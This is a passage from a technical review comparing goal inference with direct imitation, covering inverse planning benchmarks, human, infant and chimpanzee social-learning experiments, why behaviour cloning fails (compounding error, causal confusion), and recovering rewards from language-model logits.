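On PHASE, the list of goals gave the planner no special advantage. SocialGNN learned to choose among the same 36 goals, and Ying and colleagues gave Gemini the full list along with a description of the scene. But SocialGNN had little training data. The dataset's split allots 320 videos to training, or about 18 examples per goal. Elsewhere, the paper says SocialGNN was trained on 500 videos, and it doesn't reconcile the two figures. The whole collection contains 500 videos, so if the second figure is right, SocialGNN also trained on the test videos, which would make its failures harder to excuse.

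SIMPLE's main advantage was the simulator it uses to check hypotheses. This appears to be the same simulator that generated the videos, so SIMPLE's assumptions about how creatures plan and how objects move were right from the start. The informed planner in the study of simulated pedestrians had a similar advantage. SIMPLE also used the training videos to train a small network that estimates each creature's strength. To check that the simulated videos were realistic, the researchers made others in which three people steered the creatures with a keyboard. Viewers found the two kinds about equally humanlike, but SIMPLE's published scores come from the simulated videos.

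Gemini's poor results are the weakest evidence in the study against direct prediction. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and Google has since replaced it with stronger models. Its mistakes may also have had little to do with goals, since a model that can't see which creature is touching the circle won't work out which one wants it. *BabyVision* (2026), a benchmark of 388 questions about basic visual skills, found that multimodal models did far worse than people even when they didn't have to interpret behaviour.

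Some of the evidence also counts against inverse planning as an account of how people judge such scenes. SIMPLE runs about 90 simulations per video, and in each one its planner tries 1,000 possible continuations before choosing an action. Ying and colleagues doubt that people do anything like this when they see at a glance that two creatures are fighting. They suggest that people often use simple rules of thumb, and that a fast network could learn to reproduce the planner's conclusions without the simulations. Such a network would be a direct recogniser at run time, although it would have needed a planner for training.

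The comparison with the other inverse planner best shows why SIMPLE succeeded. That planner had the same goals to choose from and also used Bayes' rule, but it reduced each scene to facts such as "the creature is touching the circle" and ignored forces and weights. When neither creature in a video interfered with the other, it could often detect this, but it named the right goal only 35% of the time, partly because it could not work out which objects a creature was strong enough to push. Inverse planning therefore needs an accurate model of what the agent can do as well as a goal variable. If the commuter uses a wheelchair and the inverse planner's map leaves out the bakery's steps, the planner will conclude that she doesn't like the bakery.

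## Copying actions and inferring goals in people and other animals

People can learn from someone without working out what that person wants. Gonzalez and Chang, in *Arbitrating Computational Models of Observational Learning*, give the example of a traveller who can't read a menu. She could order whatever the customer ahead of her orders, which will get her food, but perhaps not food she likes. Or she could work out what the other customers want and follow one whose tastes match her own. The first strategy is *imitation*, repeating someone's action. The second is *emulation*, inferring the goal behind an action and then choosing one's own way to reach it.

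Researchers use "imitation" and "emulation" inconsistently. *Social learning in humans and other animals* uses "imitation" to mean copying both a goal and the actions that lead to it. *The direct perception hypothesis* describes a dispute over whether emulation requires any understanding of goals, since an animal might reproduce a result just because it saw it. This report uses "imitation" for copying without inferring a goal, and "emulation" only when the observer infers one.

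### Three slot machines

Copying actions and inferring goals usually lead to the same choice, so a test needs cases where they lead to different ones. *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning* (Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty, 2019) creates such cases with three slot machines that pay out blue, green or red tokens. Only one colour is worth money at any time, and the valuable colour changes without warning. On two thirds of trials, the participant watches another player who knows the valuable colour and always chooses well. On the rest, the participant plays. Every machine displays its odds, and on each trial one of the three is out of order.

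Suppose the left machine gives blue 75% of the time, green 20% and red 5%. The middle one gives green 75%, red 20% and blue 5%, and the right one gives red 75%, blue 20% and green 5%. The player first picks the middle machine over the left when the right one is out of order, so the valuable colour must be green or red. The player then picks the left machine over the right when the middle one is out of order, so the colour must be blue or green. Only green fits both choices. If the participant must then choose between left and middle, copying the player's latest action means going left, while a participant who has inferred the goal picks the middle machine, which is nearly four times as likely to give green.

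The imitation model gives each machine a number A, the tendency to choose it, and raises that number whenever the player chooses the machine:

A(chosen) ← A(chosen) + α·[1 − A(chosen)]

With a learning rate α of 0.3, a tendency of 0.33 rises to 0.53. The emulation model instead uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each colour is the valuable one, and then gives each machine m the value

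V(m) = Σ_c P(c is valuable)·P(m pays c)

The colour probabilities are a goal variable. They can guide choices between machines even when the player never faced those choices, whereas the tendencies only record what the player did.

Thirty people played in a brain scanner. The researchers then registered their analysis plan and had another thirty people do the same. The table gives the percentage of choices that each kind of model predicted correctly for people whose data it was not fitted to.

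| Model of the participant | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Only copies | 71.3 | 71.6 |
| Only infers the goal | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| Shifts towards whichever strategy is more reliable | 76.5 | 74.9 |
| Infers the goal, but copies the latest action when inference is unreliable | 76.5 | 76.2 |

People shifted between the strategies much as the researchers had expected. When the valuable colour changed often, the player's actions became a poor guide, and people relied more on inference. When the machines' odds were closer together (50, 30 and 20%), the goal was harder to infer, and people relied more on copying. The estimated weight on inference was 0.60 when the colour changed often and the odds were clear, and 0.47 when the colour was stable and the odds were unclear. The shift was fairly small, and most people seem to have used both strategies throughout.

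In both groups, activity in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex and the left temporoparietal junction, which is often active when people think about other minds, tracked how reliable goal inference was. The signals that the original copying model predicted did not replicate, so the researchers tried the simpler rule in the last row of the table. With that rule, they found a copying signal in both groups, in an area that helps to prepare movements. However, they chose the rule after seeing the data, so its success is weaker evidence. Like a probe, a brain scan can't show that behaviour depends on the activity it detects. Charpentier and colleagues suggest testing this by stimulating or suppressing these regions.

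### Copying as a small reward

Another experiment found copying and no sign of goal inference. In *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020) had people choose repeatedly between two symbols that won or lost a point with fixed odds. Between turns, they saw which symbol another player chose, but not whether it won. The other player was really a computer program, which picked the better symbol 80% of the time in one condition and 20% in another.

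The researchers compared three explanations of copying. Seeing a choice might briefly bias the learner's next choice, or the learner might infer what the other player prefers and take that into account. The third possibility, *value shaping*, is that the learner treats the other player's choice as if it had paid off:

Q(d) ← Q(d) + αᵢ·[1 − Q(d)]

Here d is the symbol the other player chose, Q is the learner's estimate of that symbol's value, and αᵢ is the learning rate for copying. If αᵢ is 0.1, a symbol valued at 0.20 rises to 0.28, even though the learner has won nothing from it. The arithmetic is the same as in the imitation model for the slot machines, but here copying changes the same estimates that the learner's own winnings change, so the effect lasts.

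Value shaping fitted best when the other player was skilled, and a temporary bias could not explain why copying persisted over several turns. Value shaping also best fitted the data from 302 people in a third experiment. People largely ignored the unskilled player. They may not have needed a model of that player's mind to do so, since a rule of copying more from players who agree with the learner explained the difference well.

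This result is limited evidence against goal inference because the same two symbols always appeared together, so knowing which one the other player preferred led to the same choice as copying. The participants could also learn from their own winnings, and Najar and colleagues suggest that people infer goals when they have only demonstrations to learn from.

The word "reward" should not be taken too literally either, because copying can apparently change what people choose without being pleasant in itself. In *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity* (Mauter and Liljeholm, 2026), 359 people gambled in groups of three, and the colour of the options changed according to whether the group had agreed and whether the participant had won. People came to like the colours that went with winning, but not those that went with agreement. They still tended to repeat choices that the others had shared.

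### Whom to watch, and for how long

People differ in how they combine these strategies. Charpentier, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, had 619 people play an online game in which they could learn from their own winnings or infer which token another player wanted. On average, people relied about equally on each source. Some shifted between the sources as the reliability of each changed, while others kept to a fixed mixture, used only one, or followed no useful strategy. A behavioural model fitted to the average person would misdescribe many of them. Another study, summarised in *Emulation and Imitation during Observational Learning*, found that people with more autistic traits had a weaker bias towards emulation.

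The best recent evidence for goal inference comes from a treasure hunt like the one described earlier. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 321 people looked for treasure behind barriers that only the right wizard's amulet would open. They lost three points for each step they took and one point for each step they watched another character take. A model that inferred the characters' goals and accounted for the points lost by watching predicted how many steps people watched, with an agreement of 0.89 (1 is perfect). Models without one or both of these abilities reached 0.21 at most.

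If there were few wizards and a novice stood near one of them, people watched the novice instead of the expert, since the novice's next move would show whether that wizard had the amulet. If there were many wizards, they watched the expert. A rule such as "copy whoever knows most" can't explain this. But the experiment compared watching with exploring alone, and none of the rival models copied actions, so the experiment doesn't show how often people infer a goal when they could copy instead. *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable* (2022) did include a copying rule. Its model of social inference explained how much people gained from being in larger groups, which indiscriminate copying could not.

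### Infants and the lamp

In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király reported that 14-month-olds are selective about what they copy. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* describes the experiment, in which an adult switched on a light panel with her forehead. If her hands were resting on the table, infants used their foreheads too. If she was holding a cloth around herself as though cold, they used their hands. According to the *rational imitation* account, infants reason that someone with free hands must have a good reason to use her head, whereas someone holding a cloth has no choice.

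*Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* replicated the result. Of 14 infants in each condition, 10 copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 when they were occupied. All of them also touched the lamp with their hands. But when infants had first got used to seeing the adult with her hands occupied, 11 of 15 copied the head touch. This increase would be expected if the cloth had merely distracted infants from what her head was doing. If they had instead used the cloth to infer why she used her head, getting used to it should have made no difference.

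A third explanation is that infants copy movements they can match to their own bodies. An infant who leans forward to touch the lamp usually needs both hands on the table for support. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* describes an experiment in which infants often copied the head touch even though the adult's hands were occupied, each resting on a ball on the table. The paper's own experiment found that infants could copy a new action from memory, but found no sign of rational inference. Bekkering, who co-wrote the 2002 study, later proposed with Paulus, Hunnius and Vissers that infants copy when the adult's posture matches theirs and the action has a visible effect. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that other explanations fit those results too. The original finding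 is real, but it is poor evidence that infants infer reasons.

### Goals without minds

Infants may be able to infer a goal without thinking about anyone's mind. On the *teleological stance*, they treat an action's outcome as its goal if the action is an efficient way to reach it, given any obstacles. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* gives the example of an animated ball that jumps over a barrier and reaches another ball. By nine months, infants treat reaching the other ball as its goal, because the barrier makes jumping an efficient way to get there. Efficiency seems to matter more to infants than physical possibility. At six to eight months, they looked longer at a reach that needlessly moved other objects than at an arm that snaked around an obstacle as no real arm could.

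*The practical other* argues that adults mostly understand one another in a similar way. The commuter goes to the café because it has coffee. That is a fact about the café, and it gives anyone who wants coffee a reason to go there. *Pro-social cognition* suggests that young children can make sense of actions like this before they can explain them in terms of beliefs and desires.

Teleological reasoning does not support the idea that prediction can work without goals. An infant who reasons this way still has a goal variable, because she can work out how someone would reach the same outcome in a new layout. She lacks a variable for beliefs, so she would not foresee mistakes caused by ignorance.

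A better argument for prediction without goals is that expecting efficient actions may not require representing goals. In *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants*, babies reacted to inefficient actions only when a barrier was present. The study leaves open whether babies are born with this reaction or learn it by seeing many efficient actions. The direct predictors tested on infant benchmarks learned to predict short paths from examples alone, so babies might learn the same way.

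### Reading minds or reading behaviour

The same problem has divided researchers who study chimpanzees. Premack and Woodruff asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* recounts that they showed a language-trained chimpanzee pictures of people with problems, such as a shuttered door, and she did reasonably well at picking the solution, such as a key. But she might have associated keys with doors.

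*Vicarious representation* describes a later experiment in which a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee competed for two pieces of food, one of which only the subordinate could see. The subordinate strongly preferred that piece, apparently because it knew what the dominant chimpanzee could see.

The psychologists Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that experiments of this kind cannot establish what the chimpanzee knows. Nobody can observe a mental state directly, so a chimpanzee that infers that its rival sees the food must do so from something visible, such as which way the rival is facing, and then predict that the rival will take the food. A chimpanzee that had learned a rule for predicting this from posture alone would behave the same way. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* gives an example of such a rule: someone will approach an item if her eyes are open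 and her body is turned towards it.

Call and Tomasello, quoted in *The Social Brain Is Not Enough*, reply that chimpanzees do more than learn "mindless behavioral rules", although they probably do not understand false beliefs. One reason to agree is that a behaviour reader needs a separate rule for each new experiment, while a single concept of seeing could cover many of them. But chimpanzees spend years watching each other and may have learned many rules.

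A better reply would be an experiment for which the animal cannot have learned a rule. The animal first discovers which of two unfamiliar barriers it can see through, then has to judge what someone behind each barrier can see. Because it has never watched anyone behind these barriers, it has to rely on its own experience of seeing. Dogs did not pass this test, so their skill with people may depend on cues they have learned.

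Even careful designs can leave both explanations open. In *Differing views*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2016) let a chimpanzee compete for two food sticks of equal size, one of which looked bigger to its competitor. The competitor chose first, in private. The chimpanzee then tended to avoid the stick that had looked bigger, as though it expected the competitor to have taken it. But the chimpanzee preferred that same stick when it had no competitor, so it may have assumed that its competitor shared its preference.

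Povinelli and Vonk's argument applies equally to a network such as ToMnet, which seems to understand false beliefs but might only be following a rule about distance. Researchers can at least edit a variable inside a network and see whether its predictions change, whereas with a chimpanzee they mostly have to design another experiment.

### How much copying can pass on

Copying can teach more than the actions themselves. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated learners that searched a grid for rewards, first beside an expert and then alone. None inferred the expert's goals. Some were drawn towards the expert's location, and others assigned a higher value to actions they saw it take.

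The learners that followed the expert but had no model of the grid saw their performance drop sharply when the expert left, and they did worse than similar learners that had never had an expert. The followers that built a model kept improving and eventually outperformed all the others. Following the expert had led them to useful places, which they then learned about for themselves. Their value estimates and maps of the grid came to resemble the expert's more closely than did those of model-building learners that had explored alone. When the researchers swapped two of the rewards, the learners with a model recovered.

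This is a good argument that copying can produce flexible knowledge without goal inference, but it depends on the learner receiving the same rewards as the expert. The simulation also had no learner that inferred goals, so it can't show what inference would add. Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025) conclude in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* that learning procedures takes little effort but is inflexible, and that learning goals works better when conditions change.

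People who copy can also switch to inferring goals when copying stops working, as they did with the slot machines, and they can usually tell whether they like the result. For example, a traveller who copies someone's order finds out by tasting the food. A machine that fetches the commuter's coffee can't find out whether she likes it that way. So even though people often copy without inferring a goal, copying may not be enough for a machine.

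## Why behaviour cloning fails, and which failures come from lacking a goal

Engineers have trained machines to copy people's actions since the 1960s. A cloned policy can predict the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly on recordings left out of its training and still perform badly when it acts on its own. Most of these failures have causes other than missing information about the demonstrator's goals, which makes it harder to argue from them that a policy needs goal variables.

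### How small mistakes compound

Suppose a network learns to steer by copying a careful driver. The driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so the recordings show almost nothing of what to do near the edge. A small steering error takes the car half a metre to the right, where the network is less accurate. The network then makes a larger mistake, which takes the car somewhere even less familiar. This *compounding error* doesn't affect a network that only predicts the driver's actions, because the driver stays in the middle of the lane however wrong the predictions are.

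Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound for a task of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. If the imitator disagrees with the demonstrator at an average rate of ε in the states that the demonstrator visits, then

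extra cost ≤ T²·ε

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the extra cost can reach 100² × 0.01 = 100, equivalent to a mistake at every step. If mistakes did not compound, it would be 100 × 0.01 = 1, or one step's worth.

An imitator with an error rate of one step in a hundred can get all hundred steps wrong if it always makes its mistake on the first step and never recovers. If a mistake is equally likely at every step, and the first one still makes every later step wrong, about 37 of the 100 steps go wrong on average. Ross and colleagues also cite a milder example, in which a second mistake can cancel the first and the same error rate produces about 29 wrong steps.

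The extra loss is much smaller when mistakes are easy to undo. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss on the task if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The extra loss is then at most u·T·ε, so if the demonstrator could always recover by losing three steps, an imitator with a 1% error rate would lose at most three steps in a hundred. But ε here is the error rate in the states that the imitator itself reaches, which ordinary demonstrations may not include.

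Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to collect the missing data. After ordinary cloning, the imitator acts and the engineers record the states it reaches. They ask the demonstrator what to do in each of those states, add the answers to the training data, and train again. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. In tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods. Nothing in the procedure represents a goal, but it requires a demonstrator who is willing to say what to do in situations they would never have got into.

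### When the length of the task stops mattering

The classic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, consider instead the probability that the imitator departs from the demonstrator at any point in an episode. Until the first departure both have passed through the same states, so nothing has had a chance to compound. Cloning limits this probability directly if it minimises the log loss, the same kind of loss that ToMnet and language models use. The result is

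reward lost ≤ 8R·log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the largest total reward available in an episode, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and n is the number of recorded episodes. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and the length of the task does not appear in it. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the learner has 1,000 candidate policies and 1,000 recorded episodes. With δ = 0.05, the imitator's success rate is at most 8.5 percentage points below the demonstrator's, whether an episode lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

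This result assumes that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates, that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, and that the number of candidates does not grow with the length of the task. The last assumption is reasonable if a single network chooses the action at every step. If the task gives a reward at each step, R grows with the length, and so does the loss. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the number of recordings needed can still grow with the square of the length.

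Foster and colleagues found that imitators did no worse in longer episodes in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. They proved that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, methods that query the demonstrator cannot improve on this kind of cloning. DAgger, one such method, may still help in practice, for example when no available policy matches the demonstrator exactly.

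### Why steering is harder than typing

An imitator can match a demonstrator's keystroke exactly, but it will nearly always miss a steering angle by some fraction of a degree. The probability of departing from the demonstrator is then close to 1, and the argument of Foster and colleagues no longer helps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can then grow exponentially, even in systems that seem safe. In the systems they study, the effect of a disturbance fades exponentially, both when nobody intervenes and when the demonstrator is in control. Yet the imitator's error in use can be at least proportional to

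1.05^H × (the best achievable error on the demonstrator's data)

up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. The first factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator's policy would destabilise the other system, and the learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it has. An imitator that copies well will therefore destabilise one of them. Doing nothing would keep either system stable but would be a poor imitation. In a simulation of such a system, sending random commands or none at all caused larger errors at first, but eventually did better than every learned policy.

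The theorem assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to actions and cannot experiment with it or consult the demonstrator. It also assumes that the imitator's response changes smoothly with the state and depends only on the current state, and that any randomness in its actions is the same in every state. The result does not depend on how the learner uses the recordings, so it covers inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction, and even methods that receive the true reward. Knowing the goal is therefore not enough to stop errors compounding. A learner that knew how the system responds could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable.

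*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer et al., 2025) shows that two common robotics practices can prevent the exponential growth in error.

In *action chunking*, the policy observes once, chooses several actions, and carries them all out before observing again. This keeps it from reacting badly to its own small errors and gives a stable system time to absorb them. The policy's error in use is then at most a constant multiple of its error on the demonstrator's data, however long the task. For this to work, the system must absorb errors on its own, and the learned policy must be stable in the model of the system that it implicitly relies on. The chunks must also be long enough, and the policy must carry them out in full, because predicting eight actions but using only the first does not give the same protection.

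If the system does not absorb errors on its own, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can guarantee that errors won't grow exponentially, so engineers have to change the demonstrations. In *noise injection*, they slightly disturb the demonstrator's actions while recording what the demonstrator meant to do, so that the data show how to recover. They then train on a mixture of disturbed and ordinary recordings. The error in use is at most proportional to the length of the task multiplied by the error on those recordings, provided the demonstrator can keep the system stable and the system and policies are smooth. On a simulated running robot, noise injection worked about as well as DAgger. Chunking did very badly there because the robot is unstable without constant feedback.

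Real tasks may not often meet the condition for chunking. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, slightly altered single actions in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and tracked whether the resulting error grew or shrank. The result was unclear in most states. In the rest, the error grew more often than it shrank, and giving the policy a new observation after every step rarely made it shrink.

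Chunking nevertheless works well in practice, so it probably has other benefits. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that on 90 simulated robot tasks, policies that chose each action from an observation several steps old did at least as well as chunking. Part of the reason is that people's recorded actions were easier to predict from the camera view ten steps earlier than from the current one. In other tasks a fixed delay was not enough, but a randomly varied delay was. Lazzati and colleagues compare this to averaging the outputs of several policies. None of these explanations involves goals.

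### Copying the wrong cue

An imitator can also learn to respond to the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees only the road. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the network without the dashboard drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and a driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next, so the rule "brake if the light is on" predicts the driver's actions accurately. When the network drives by this rule, it never starts braking, because the light comes on only after it brakes.

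In *causal confusion*, an imitator treats something that merely accompanies an action as its cause. The usual check on a predictor, its accuracy on recordings held back from training, can favour the confused model. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment that compared two imitators, only one of which received the car's recent path. The imitator given the path predicted the held-back recordings better, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

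Collecting more demonstrations does not reliably fix this problem. When de Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to the inputs in five control tasks and games, the imitators either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same performance or never reached it. To address this, they trained one network that could work with any of the 2ⁿ subsets of its n inputs, then searched for the subset that drives the demonstrator's behaviour. They searched either by asking the demonstrator what to do in states where different versions of the policy disagreed, or by letting the versions act and comparing the total reward each earned per episode. Both methods helped in the two simpler control tasks, but only comparing rewards worked in the Atari games.

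Other fixes use neither a reward nor further questions. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while they played Atari games or drove in a simulator, and trained the imitator to attend to the same places. This improved on plain cloning by almost three times as much as other methods did in the games, and by nearly twice as much in driving.

Removing an input is sometimes enough to fix a cloning failure. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, studied a small module that learns to correct a robot's actions from an operator's interventions. Its training target is the operator's action minus the robot's planned action. If the module also receives the planned action as an input, it can cancel that action out, and must then learn the operator's whole behaviour from a handful of corrections. They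 prove that training the module is then equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, so collecting more corrections does not remove the shortcut. Without that input, and with two hours of human data, the robot's success rate at plugging a connector into a socket rose from 10% to 53%.

Guo and colleagues regard causal confusion as a persistent risk because each known case has needed its own fix or laborious questioning of the demonstrator. They also note that some researchers reject the causal explanation and attribute these failures to the same feedback that makes errors compound, in which a policy's actions change what it sees next. The two problems overlap, since the braking rule fails only when the network's own actions control the light. But a network that steers perfectly could still brake only when the light is already on.

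### What the demonstrator knew

In the brake-light example, the network could have seen the pedestrian, but sometimes the imitator can't observe the real cause of the demonstrator's action. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) summarises work by Ortega and colleagues on hidden variables that affect both the situation and the demonstrator's action. These variables create a correlation between the two that misleads the imitator.

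Suppose that only one of two cafés opens each day, more or less at random, and that a friend texts the commuter each morning to say which. She turns left or right accordingly and walks straight in. A machine learns to fetch her coffee by copying her route, but it can't see the texts. The recordings show as many left turns as right turns, with nothing visible to predict which she will take, so the machine turns at random. Half the time it arrives at a locked café, and it hasn't learned to check the sign on the door because she never needed to.

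The machine's own choices can mislead it further. In the recordings, a left turn is reliable evidence that the left-hand café is open, because the commuter had read the text. The machine turns left without that information, but a network trained on her walks processes both turns the same way. More recordings would only strengthen the association between turning left and the café being open.

Asking her for help would solve part of the problem. She could teach the machine to turn back from a locked door, but her advice at the corner would still depend on the text, which the machine can't read. The simplest fix is to let the machine read the texts, but someone would first have to realise that they matter.

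### Which failures a goal would fix

A failure comes from lacking a goal if an imitator that copied the demonstrator perfectly in every recorded situation would still fail, and a planner that knew the demonstrator's goal would succeed.

Compounding error does not meet the first condition, because an imitator that makes no mistakes has nothing to compound. The problem is data coverage, since the recordings don't show what to do after a mistake. Fixes include supplying the missing data, changing how the policy acts, and using reinforcement learning on a reward computed from the imitator. A planner could also recover from a wrong turn by working out a new route, but it would need a map as well as a goal. The theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues shows that the goal may not be enough without the map.

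The blocked café door meets both conditions. A perfect copy of the commuter's usual route leads into the scaffolding, while a planner given her goal could try the bakery. The guarantees from Foster, Zhang and their colleagues don't apply here, because they assume the imitator acts in the same world as the demonstrator.

Recordings of blocked doors would fix this failure, and so would DAgger if the machine met a blocked door during training, because the commuter would say where to go instead. One could therefore call this a coverage problem too, but the missing situations are much harder to collect. An imitator's own mistakes lead it to the states where it needs more data, whereas changes in the world can come from anywhere and can combine in many ways. Ten coffee shops that may each be open or closed give 1,024 combinations. A planner with a map could handle all of them with eleven numbers,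 one for how much the commuter likes each shop's coffee and one for how much she dislikes walking.

A direct predictor wouldn't need training data on all 1,024 combinations either. ToMnet's predictions carried over to new mazes, and a network trained on recordings of people coping with enough closed shops might also predict what they do under new combinations. The boundary between the two kinds of failure therefore depends on how varied the recordings are. A goal variable helps most when a person's recorded behaviour is repetitive and the world then changes.

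Causal confusion is harder to classify. Unlike an ordinary gap in the data, it can persist however many similar recordings the imitator gets. The most successful method of de Haan and colleagues used rewards, but this doesn't show that the imitator had lacked a goal. The rewards only helped the researchers choose which inputs the policy should use, and the finished policy contained no goal. Using gaze data or hiding the dashboard can also reduce causal confusion, without any reward.

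A goal inferred from the same recordings could be wrong in the same way. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm whose input included the dashboard might infer that the driver likes to stand still while the light is on. A planner that pursued this goal would drive no better than the confused imitator. Causal confusion is therefore a separate kind of failure. It comes from misjudging what caused the behaviour, which can happen with or without a goal variable, and correcting it takes an experiment or outside information about what matters.

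Identifying the right causes also wouldn't be enough at the blocked door. The machine could learn that she turns left only because the café is open, and therefore that turning left is pointless today. But it wouldn't learn to try the bakery, because none of her recorded actions went there.

Knowing that she wanted coffee would help a machine that couldn't see the texts, because it could plan with the information it had, for instance by phoning both cafés before setting out. But her preferences would be harder to infer without the texts. An observer might conclude that she likes variety, when in fact she goes wherever she can get in.

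The closest experimental evidence on the blocked-door problem comes from robots that receive their goal in words. Guo and colleagues cite studies in which general-purpose robot policies tied their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignored the instruction, and others in which changing the wording made little difference to what the robots did. This is causal confusion about the goal. If a kitchen scene in the training data nearly always comes with the instruction to pick up the cup, the network can predict the action from the scene and reach a low loss without using the words. When someone then asks for the plate, the robot may still reach for the cup. Giving an imitator a goal as an input is therefore not enough to let users set its goal. The training data also need to include the same scene with different goals that call for different actions.

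## Computing a reward from a trained imitator

A planner needs a reward function, but a cloned policy supplies only probabilities. If people choose in the slightly random way that Boltzmann-rational models describe, a known formula links the probabilities of their choices to their rewards, and an engineer can invert it to compute rewards from probabilities. Some researchers have concluded that every language model already contains a reward function, although nobody trained it to have one. The central algebra is correct, but it is less clear that a machine can learn what anyone wants from the result.

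### From rewards to probabilities and back

*Maximum-entropy IRL* looks for a reward under which the demonstrator does well compared with the best rival policy. The rival's score includes a bonus for being unpredictable:

max over r, min over π: E_demonstrator[Σ r] − E_π[Σ (r + α·entropy)]

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. The *temperature*, α, sets the size of the bonus. Without the bonus, a reward of zero everywhere would explain any behaviour, because every policy would be equally good. With the bonus, an agent with zero reward would act at random, so explaining purposeful behaviour requires a different reward.

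For any given reward, the best rival has a simple form. If each action leads to one definite next state s′, and later rewards count in full, then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = α·log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

Q is the *soft Q-function*, the long-run value of an action for an agent that is also rewarded for acting randomly. V is the *soft value* of a state, the value of the best action there plus a little extra for having alternatives. The last line is the Boltzmann rule from inverse planning, with β = 1/α.

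The commuter values the café at 7, the bakery at 4 and going without coffee at 0. At a temperature of 1, the soft value of standing at the corner is 7.05, and she goes to the café 95% of the time and to the bakery 5%. An observer who knew only these percentages could take the log of their ratio and find that she values the café about 3 more than the bakery. But the observer couldn't tell whether the values were 7 and 4 or 107 and 104.

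Rearranging the first line gives the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

Most IRL algorithms propose a reward, train a policy on it, compare that policy with the demonstrator, and then adjust the reward and start again. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid this loop. Since Q determines both the policy and the reward, they search for Q alone. When the learner has only recordings to work from, one version of their method minimises

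−average of [Q(s, a) − V(s)] + c·average of [Q(s, a) − γV(s′)]²

where γ is the discount on later rewards and c sets the strength of the second term. At a temperature of 1, Q − V is the log of the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated action, so the first term is the ordinary loss of behaviour cloning. The second term penalises large rewards.

With this method, a learner that could also practise in the environment needed only one demonstration to reach over 90% of the expert's score on all five simulated robots tested. On one of them, a hopping robot, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones.

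### Why a language model's logits solve the problem

In text generation, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. Every action has a certain result, so computing V(s′) does not require a model of the world. If later rewards count in full and there is no penalty on large rewards, IQ-Learn scores a recorded text of T tokens by its total reward minus the soft value of the prompt, s₁. The values of the intermediate states then regroup:

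Σₜ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₁) = Σₜ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] = α·Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

(The value after the final token is zero by convention.) The right-hand side is the log-likelihood of the text, which language models learn to maximise in their basic training. A model computes its probabilities by applying a softmax to its logits, just as the rival policy applies one to Q. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, conclude that the logits of a trained model already solve the IRL problem, with no further training. The reward for a token is

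r̂(s, a) = α·log π̂(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

and for a whole answer the values cancel, apart from the prompt's:

r̂(answer) = α·log π̂(answer | prompt) + V(prompt)

The equivalence depends on dropping the penalty. Many soft Q-functions give the same policy, and IQ-Learn uses the penalty to select one of them. Without the penalty, IQ-Learn reduces to behaviour cloning, and any logits that produce the right probabilities are a solution.

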